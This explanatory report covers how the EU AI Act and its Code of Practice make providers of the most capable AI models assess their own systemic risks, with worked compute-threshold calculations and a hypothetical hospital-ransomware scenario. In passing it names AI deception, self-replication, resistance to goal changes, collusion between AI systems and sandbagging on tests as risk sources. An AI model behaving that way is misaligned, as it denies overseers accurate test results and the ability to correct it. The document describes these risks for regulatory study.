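# How AI providers assess their own systemic risks under the EU AI Act

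## What does the EU ask of the most capable AI models, and why is no approval needed before release?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. Most of its articles concern AI systems, which are finished applications such as software that sorts CVs or scores exams. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview places these systems on four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring down to uses with little or no risk. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models on which many such applications run, and its heaviest duties fall on the developers of the most capable models. These developers need no permission to release a model in the EU, but they must assess and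 reduce its risks themselves, notify the Commission and keep records, and they face fines if they fall short.

### The main terms

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. A chatbot, with its website, user accounts and filters, is a system, and the model is the trained network inside it that produces the answers.

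The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. "Placing on the market" means first making the model available for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Under Article 2 of the Act, the provider's location makes no difference, so a company in California or Hangzhou that offers a model in the EU is a provider on the same terms as one in Paris. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current text of that article.

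The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. It has no separate legal existence, since the Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats references to the Office as references to the Commission. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as Marcelin notes.

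Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies from the model's developer to the firms selling products made with it. Roughly, a systemic risk is a large-scale danger that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A harm that much weaker models could also cause falls outside the definition.

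The definition specifies neither a probability nor a scale of damage, and the standard it uses changes whenever the best models improve. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, compares it with the older use of the term in finance, where systemic risk is the risk that one institution's failure brings down others that depend on it. Financial regulators have well-documented cases to study, such as the 2008 mortgage crisis. The risks of general-purpose models arise largely from the models' interaction with society, and Carey calls these risks speculative and diffuse by comparison.

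The Act classifies a model with high-impact capabilities as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or a covered model for short. The law presumes a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models on its own initiative.

### The four duties

Article 55(1) obliges the provider of a covered model to do the following:

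- Evaluate the model, using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously, and the provider must document those tests.
- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. The duty extends to risks from the development of the model as well as from its release and its use.
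- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, the report also goes to national authorities.
- Protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it depends on, with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

These duties add to those that Article 53 places on providers of general-purpose models in general: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content.

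Article 55 is short for the amount of work it implies. It lists no tests, sets no level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, and doesn't define "adequate". The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to, for example, a death, serious harm to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so a provider has to work out how the term applies to a model that other companies have built into their own products. The second duty leaves the most to the provider's judgment, since the provider decides in the first instance which systemic risks are possible, how serious they are, and how much mitigation is enough. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025, exists mainly to turn that duty into a procedure.

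### Release without approval

Chapter V does not require a provider to get an authority's approval before releasing a covered model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it, but does not have to wait for an answer. The only ruling a provider can seek at this stage is on classification. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the four duties apply, but the rejection does not keep the model off the market. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it uses that power in response to a problem.

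The Act treats high-risk AI systems somewhat differently. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which formally demonstrates that the system meets requirements listed in the Act. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. An independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must take part for biometric systems where the provider has not fully applied the relevant technical standards, and for many products that already need outside certification under other EU laws. But for most of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring, Article 43(2) prescribes "internal control", in which the provider checks its own system without a notified body. Both regimes therefore use self-assessment, but only the high-risk regime has a fixed list of requirements,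 a signed declaration that the product meets them, and a rule that all of this must be complete before the first sale.

### How the design came about

The Commission modelled its 2021 proposal for the AI Act on EU product-safety law, in which a product's intended use largely determines how strict the rules are. ChatGPT, which appeared almost two years later, did not fit this approach because the model behind it had no single intended use. Carey describes how the negotiations then turned to "foundation models", the usual name at the time for large models that others can adapt to many tasks, and how the concept of systemic risk was added to the text late in the process.

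Parliament wanted binding rules for these models. The text it approved in 2023 would have required makers of generative models to submit to safety checks and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data, according to GZERO Media. Parliament then had to agree a final version with the Council and the Commission, and in November 2023 the three largest member states, France, Germany and Italy, opposed this approach. Their joint paper favoured "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to the Reuters report in Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023) reported that the three governments opposed statutory regulation of foundation models and meant the codes to fill an interim period. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push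 for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first, but developers would have to publish model cards, short documents describing a model and its limits.

The governments gave two main reasons, which TechInformed quoted from the paper. They argued that the law should regulate uses because the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They also objected to "un-tested norms", or legal requirements for a technology that nobody had yet tried to regulate. Industrial policy also played a part, since Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were developing foundation models and had pressed for lighter rules.

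The argument for regulating applications rather than models is persuasive for a CV sorter, because the same model can draft poems or reject job applicants, and only the second use calls for rules on discrimination. The argument is much weaker for a model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack. That danger is present in every product built on the model, and a small company using the model is poorly placed to test for it. The objection to untested norms has proved stronger, because there was, and still is, little agreement on how to measure such dangers.

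Critics of the joint paper mainly objected that no one outside the companies would check whether they followed such a code of conduct, and that companies would face no sanction for breaking it. AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern on 28 November 2023.

Negotiators reached a two-tier compromise in December 2023. Providers of general-purpose models have transparency and copyright duties, with exemptions for some openly licensed models. Providers of covered models also have the four duties in Article 55. Parliament got obligations in the law itself, backed by fines, while the three governments got much of their method, in which providers carry out their own assessments and a code supplies the detail. Unlike the code in the governments' paper, this one was drafted by independent experts, the Commission assesses whether it is adequate, and a provider that stays outside it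 must still meet the legal duties in some other way. The definition of systemic risk ties the risk to the model's capabilities rather than to any particular application, which also departs from the governments' reasoning.

Legal scholars have since criticized the result. Carey calls the arrangement co-regulation, a mixture of binding law and standards set largely by industry, and argues that it lets private companies make the key decisions about what systemic risk includes. Carey says the law gives an appearance of action while leaving open whether the risks exist and how far they extend. Carey also objects that a model is classified only as carrying systemic risk or not, while the rules for systems have several levels. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* finds many unclear points and contradictions in the provisions added during the negotiations. Christoph Winter,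 general editor of a new legal commentary on Chapter V, is milder. In Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Winter says that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation.

Carey does not conclude that the EU should leave these models alone, and the criticism does not by itself justify prior approval. An authority that had to approve each model would need criteria for refusing, and in 2023 lawmakers had none to give it. The high-risk rules show what can happen when a procedure becomes law before its criteria are ready. The technical standards for high-risk systems and the national bodies meant to oversee the assessments both arrived late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cited both delays and postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex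 III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone the duties for covered models.

### When the rules apply

The duties for providers of general-purpose models, including the four in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, examine models and impose fines began. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

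During the first year, the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission prefers to use these talks first and expected to continue or intensify them after August 2026, keeping its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

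The Digital Omnibus, now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before those powers began, as the law firm COBALT reports. Within Chapter V it replaces only Article 56(6), on codes of practice, and leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. The AI Office and a board of member-state representatives previously shared the task of assessing whether a code was adequate. The Commission now does this, though it must take the board's opinion into account. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that formal approval is unnecessary because codes have only limited legal effect. Articles 53 and 55 still mention an "approved" code of practice, but the recital suggests that providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

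Outside Chapter V, the same regulation extends the AI Office's supervision to most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so a single authority will often oversee both the model and the chatbot made from it. A new sentence in Article 64 entitles the Office to adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

### The regime in six steps

The regime involves six steps for the provider of a new covered model. Article 55 does not set a strict order for the middle steps, and in practice they overlap.

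1. Notify. The provider tells the Commission that a model meets the criterion, or will meet it, which can happen while training is still under way.
2. Assess. It identifies the systemic risks the model could pose, tests the model for them, and judges how serious they are.
3. Mitigate. It puts safeguards and security measures in place until it considers the remaining risk acceptable.
4. Document. It records the work. Under the Code of Practice this means a standing Safety and Security Framework for the company and a Model Report for each model.
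5. Release. It places the model on the market on its own decision.
6. Answer for it. It reports serious incidents, keeps its assessment up to date, and responds to the AI Office, which can demand evidence, order changes and impose fines.

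## Which models are covered, and how does a provider notify the AI Office?

Only a general-purpose model can be a covered model. Article 3(63) of the Act requires such a model to have "significant generality" and be competent at a wide range of distinct tasks, but it sets no test for either. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, typically takes about that much compute. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that doesn't meet these criteria is still general-purpose if it can handle a wide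 range of tasks.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them needs a good argument. They date from 18 July 2025, and the Commission does not appear to have revised them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) refers to guidelines of 28 April and 18 July 2026, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text, including the 10²³ criterion.

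### The two routes in Article 51

Article 51, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces in full, gives two ways for a general-purpose model to become a covered model. One is to have high-impact capabilities. As soon as a model has them, its provider has the extra duties, without any decision by the Commission. Capability is hard to measure, so coverage usually rests on the presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. In early 2025 the European Commission estimated that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros, and said that a handful of companies were developing covered models.

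The other route is designation by the Commission, which can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria are in Annex XIII and, according to Recital 111 and Carey, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, its access to tools and its number of users. A widely used model can therefore be a candidate even if it took little compute to train. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

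### The arithmetic of the threshold

For an ordinary large language model, the European Commission's guidelines accept a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers split text into word fragments called tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Roughly two (a multiplication and an addition) are needed to make the model's prediction, and roughly four more to calculate how to correct it.

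Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, and Meta released it in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later, has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would also be well above the line. But DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse model. Much of it consists of parallel blocks, or "experts", and for each token a routing mechanism switches on only a few of them. About 37 billion parameters do any work on a given token, so the right calculation is:

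6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a third of the threshold. The guidelines give the short formula only for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Their more general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, and it gives the same result because unused parameters perform no operations.

A sparse model can spread knowledge and specialised skills over all its parameters but use only a fraction of them at a time, which saves compute. DeepSeek reported that its model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute. The law presumes that Llama 3.1 405B has high-impact capabilities but does not presume this of DeepSeek's model.

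Newer sparse models can stay under the threshold for the same reason. A model with 37 billion active parameters crosses it only after training on about 45 trillion tokens, three times DeepSeek-V3's total, while one with 100 billion active parameters crosses it after about 17 trillion. Outsiders cannot do this calculation for the strongest closed models, because their developers generally publish neither the active parameter count nor the number of training tokens.

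A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. With the guidelines' figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation), 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or about 2,600 chips running for 90 days. Leading developers now have far larger clusters.

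### What a provider has to count

The short formula covers a single training run, but the Act counts cumulative compute, including compute used for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. If it merges existing models or starts from an older one, the compute used to create those models also counts. By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the graded results, seems to count in full. A model that is below the threshold after its main training run may therefore cross it later.

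Providers may leave out from their compute count safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that only score the main model's answers. They may also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. This last exclusion is a second way for a strong model to stay under the threshold. A company could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, distil it, and count only the compute used to train the small model and to generate any unpublished data for it with the large one.

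Estimates may be off by up to 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵.

### A threshold from 2023

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators this way. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows that the Digital Omnibus left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

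A higher compute threshold would exclude models that are no longer near the frontier, but it would also leave efficient sparse or distilled models even further below the threshold. Covering those models requires a measure of capability, which the Act permits but the Commission has not yet adopted. Providers can estimate compute before training begins, which they can't do with benchmark scores, and the notification procedure depends on this.

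### Notifying the Commission

The two-week notification period in Article 52(1) can start while the model is still in training. According to Recital 112, developers allocate compute well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the two weeks begin then, which may be many months before release. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and planned compute for as long as the model exists.

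The notification can be brief. It must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations.

The guidelines leave a gap for strong models below the compute threshold. Article 52(1) applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a), however the provider learns of them. But the guidelines tie notification to the *presumption* of such capabilities. Until the Commission adopts other benchmarks, the only triggers are passing 10²⁵ FLOP and substantially modifying a model that is already covered. On that reading, the developer of a sparse model that equals the best in the world at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP has nothing to notify, although Article 51 arguably classifies the model as covered. The Commission would have to notice the model and designate it.

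### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

A provider that contests the classification in its notification has the best chance if it argues that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute used to train it. The provider bears the burden of proof and supports this argument with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is not finished. The European Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the size of the training data and the tools the model will use. Citing safeguards does not help, because the Commission considers that a model whose risks need mitigation still poses those risks.

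The Commission will compare the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and consider how far its compute exceeds the threshold. So if a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been near the frontier in 2023, its provider could reasonably argue in 2026 that it doesn't pose systemic risk. If the threshold stays where it is, this procedure is the main way for providers to keep the growing number of ordinary models above it from being classified as systemic-risk models.

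Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps, and the duties for covered models apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or the original information proves seriously wrong.

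### Designation, reassessment and the list

The Commission has been able to take decisions under Article 52 since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. If it designates a model that the provider failed to notify, the duties apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine. Designation under the Annex XIII criteria takes effect only when the provider learns of it, because the provider had no threshold to check its model against.

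A provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation. It must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since that decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of covered models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no date for the first version. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list. Its *General FAQ* on these rules explains notification and designation at some length but does not mention a list. Without the list, a company that builds on a model has no official way to look up whether the model is covered, and researchers cannot check whether a provider that should have notified has done so.

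### When a model's life begins, and when an update is a new model

Developers keep changing their models after release, so the law needs a rule for what counts as one model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, counts as work on the same model. The provider must therefore assess risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. How far this applies to models the provider never releases is a separate question.

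The broad definition saves providers from redoing the paperwork with every update, but it may also delay compliance. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this later deadline to their entire lifecycle. A provider that keeps improving an old base model could apparently keep that deadline for the improved versions. It is less clear whether a distilled model counts as a new one. The guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that blur the line between models, yet they let a provider ignore the parent's training compute, as if the distilled model were new.

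### The one-third rule for modifiers

A company that modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a covered model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

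For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the threshold for a covered model. Fine-tuning all of its parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than 0.1% of the original training compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

A company that passes the limit with a covered model becomes the provider of a new covered model and must notify the Commission. A company can also create a covered model by modifying one that was not covered. For example, continuing to train DeepSeek-V3 with another 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would use well over a third of the original 3.3 × 10²⁴. The compute used to train the existing weights also counts, so the total would be 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the 10²⁵ threshold.

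The Commission's reason for the rule is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification changes the risks. This is sensible for added capabilities but less convincing for safeguards, which someone with access to the weights can often remove with very little compute. Recital 110 lists the potential to remove guardrails as a factor in systemic risk. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a dangerous modification that uses little compute as significant, though its FAQ leaves less room for this by saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass one third. In most cases, then, the original provider has to anticipate such modifications, which is hardest for a developer that publishes its weights.

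A company can also become a provider without training a model. If a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded the EU market and another company builds that developer's model into a product sold there, the second company is the model's provider.

### The case of ESM3

The requirement of generality also determines how the Act treats specialised scientific models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3, a protein-design model from the company EvolutionaryScale, is hazardous but that the rules do not cover it. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can download the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, for free. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters run only on the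 company's servers, behind safety filters.

Qureshi and Griffith's team divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing and weaponising an agent. They based these judgments on the model's documentation, without experiments, and describe them as subjective. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who consider current biological tools unlikely to add much to real-world risk. The team's analysis is a reasonable case for requiring someone to assess ESM3, but it does not establish how dangerous the model is.

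Their legal argument begins with an ambiguity in the Act. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training (learning from unlabelled data) has significant generality, which would include ESM3. But Recital 99 gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as typical examples, which counts against including it. The guidelines resolve the ambiguity against biological models by requiring language, text-to-image or text-to-video generation, whereas ESM3 produces amino-acid sequences and atomic coordinates. They also list models of "physical systems" among those that are normally not covered.

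Qureshi and colleagues put the smallest version's training compute at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the 10²³ criterion, but this doesn't match the model size and training data they report. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training 1.4 billion parameters on 771 billion tokens takes only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Their figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. The downloadable model, on which their worry about misuse mainly rests, therefore seems to fail the Commission's test on compute as well as on language.

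The guidelines still include a model that fails that test if, exceptionally, it shows significant generality. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures, annotate functions and design proteins from partial information. These distinct tasks all concern proteins, and neither the Act nor the guidelines specify whether breadth within one science is enough. The more natural reading is that it isn't, since the guidelines also exclude models that play video games or generate music, even though these cover a good deal of variety within one field.

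Designation does not solve this problem, because Article 51 allows the Commission to designate only "a general-purpose AI model". Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, which Qureshi's team take as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. But that entry would still have a purpose if ESM3 were not covered, because a general-purpose model may handle biological sequences alongside text.

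The paper recommends that the Commission designate ESM3 on a broad reading of "generality" and revise the guidelines to match. Neither step needs new legislation, but both would depend on the Court of Justice accepting that reading. If the Court rejected it, Parliament and the Council would have to amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate dangerous specialised models directly, or deal with those models in other laws, such as the EU's export controls or the proposed Biotech Act.

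## How does a provider assess systemic risk under the Code of Practice?

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes systemic risk assessment as a loop. The provider identifies the systemic risks of its model (Commitment 2), analyses each of them (Commitment 3) and decides whether they are acceptable (Commitment 4). If they are not, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the loop.

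A signatory must complete this loop before it places a model on the market. It must repeat the loop when something undermines its reasons for accepting the risks, such as a serious incident or a large gain in capability. In between, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, for example after a certain amount of training compute. It may reuse earlier work that is still valid.

The procedure contains very few numbers. The chairs who led the drafting warned in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the final version would probably have no performance indicators. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, also describes the final text as having less detail on risk assessment and relying more on general principles. Much therefore depends on the terms "appropriate" and "state of the art". The glossary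 defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond "best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that providers of covered models accept as the best at the time, so the industry partly sets its own standard.

### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever its model looks like. Appendix 1 of the chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, defines them roughly as follows:

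- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN).** The model could enable attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for example by making them much easier for an attacker to obtain or much more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception by the model, self-replication, resistance to changes in its goals, and autonomous work on improving AI.
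- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

A provider may conclude that its model poses little risk in one of these areas, but only after analysing the risk. A provider whose model is weak at biology still has to write a CBRN scenario and run tests.

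Measure 2.1 also requires the provider to look for other systemic risks by listing candidates under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. Appendix 1 gives examples the provider must draw on, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment or to democratic processes, concentration of power, and child sexual abuse material. The provider also considers past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.

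The provider then examines the nature and sources of each candidate risk. The essential characteristics are the three conditions in the Act's definition, including that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Other characteristics count in favour of including a risk but are not essential. Examples are harm that spreads too fast for countermeasures, harm that is hard to reverse, and large-scale harm that a handful of people could cause.

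The sources of risk include 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning and tool use, and 10 "propensities", or tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as discriminatory bias. Some are especially relevant to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the ability to learn new tasks and collusion with other AI systems as examples.

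The provider decides which candidate risks qualify as systemic. Suppose many banks use the same model to help judge loan applications, and the model is biased against applicants from certain districts. The provider has to consider discrimination as a candidate risk. But if it concludes that much weaker models are just as biased, the provider can argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and remove it. The Code then requires no further analysis of that risk, although the provider must describe how it identified risks in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office.

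For every risk that remains, the provider writes "systemic risk scenarios", which describe how the risk might lead to harm. The Code lets the provider choose how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as the number and level of detail are appropriate. This choice affects the rest of the assessment, because the attacker in the scenario determines how thorough the tests must be.

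### Analysing each risk

The analysis starts with information that does not depend on the particular model. The provider might review the scientific literature, study databases of past incidents, interview experts, or compare the abilities of other models on the market. For harms to particular groups, it can survey or consult the people affected. The provider decides which of these methods to use and how thoroughly to apply them.

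The provider then tests the model. The tests can include question sets, simulated tasks, attacks by human testers, and experiments that measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find unexpected behaviour. The results must be statistically sound, reproducible and informative about how the model behaves outside the test environment.

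The most demanding rules concern elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities. A model that fails a task after one plain instruction may succeed with better instructions, more computing time, extra tools or more training. Appendix 3 requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who would misuse the model in the scenario, and to at least match the conditions of expected use, such as the tools that customers will connect. Testers must also minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model detects a test and deliberately performs badly.

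Under the appendix, test teams also need adequate computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Testing time of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. If the provider's decision depends on safeguards, the team must test those too, including against people who try to get around them. Independent external evaluators must usually run their own tests in addition to the provider's.

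These rules make it harder for a provider to pass its own tests by putting little effort into them. But the required effort still depends on the scenario. A provider that assumes a lone amateur has to do less than one that assumes a well-funded group, and the Code does not specify which to assume.

Test results show what a model can do, but not how much harm will follow. The provider therefore has to model the risk by tracing the steps from the model's abilities to the damage, and then estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid of likelihood and impact, or a range of percentages and euros. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers already include basic risk grids in their safety frameworks.

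Allowing verbal estimates is reasonable where the evidence can't support a number, since a precise probability for an AI-assisted pandemic would be mostly invention. But outsiders then can't tell whether "moderate" means the same thing at two companies. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code gives too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working risk management system, and this criticism seems justified for this step.

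The analysis continues after release. The provider monitors how people use the model, for example through user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware. If it runs its own chatbot on the model, it must monitor the model there too. The findings can start the loop again.

### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The Code leaves it to providers to define acceptable risk. Measure 4.1 requires each provider to write its criteria in its Safety and Security Framework, justify them, and apply them to each identified risk and to the overall risk.

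For the four specified risks, the criteria must include systemic risk tiers. The provider defines the tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, and may add other measures such as estimates of harm. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The third draft of the Code required providers to identify an unacceptable tier for each selected risk, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. The final text has no such rule, although *Global AI Governance Overview* still lists "unacceptable risk thresholds" among the Code's requirements. A provider could write a Framework in which even the highest tier is acceptable with strong enough safeguards, as long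 as it can justify this.

The provider must also add a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that understated its abilities, and safeguards that fail or are easier to evade than expected. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate but doesn't specify its size.

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may continue developing a model, release it or use it only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or are likely to become so soon, the provider must take the necessary steps, such as withholding the model, restricting access to it, or withdrawing it if it is already on the market. Before going ahead, the provider must add safeguards and assess the risks again.

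The provider therefore chooses the scenarios, the tests, the tiers, the size of the margin and the level of harm it will accept, and then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code requires the provider to explain those choices, and the AI Office can question them.

### A worked example

The company and all the figures in the following example are invented. The company is about to release a model with strong programming skills and plans to sell access to it online, including as an agent that can run commands on a customer's computer.

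**Scenario.** Cyber offence is one of the four specified risks, so the company has to assess it. It writes several scenarios, including one about a criminal gang of five people with ordinary IT skills. The gang now rents hacking tools and attacks one hospital at a time, encrypting its files and demanding a ransom. With the model, the gang could find security flaws by itself and attack many hospitals at once.

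**Background information.** The company estimates from incident records and interviews that gangs like this carry out 10 successful attacks on EU hospitals a year, each costing an average of €4 million.

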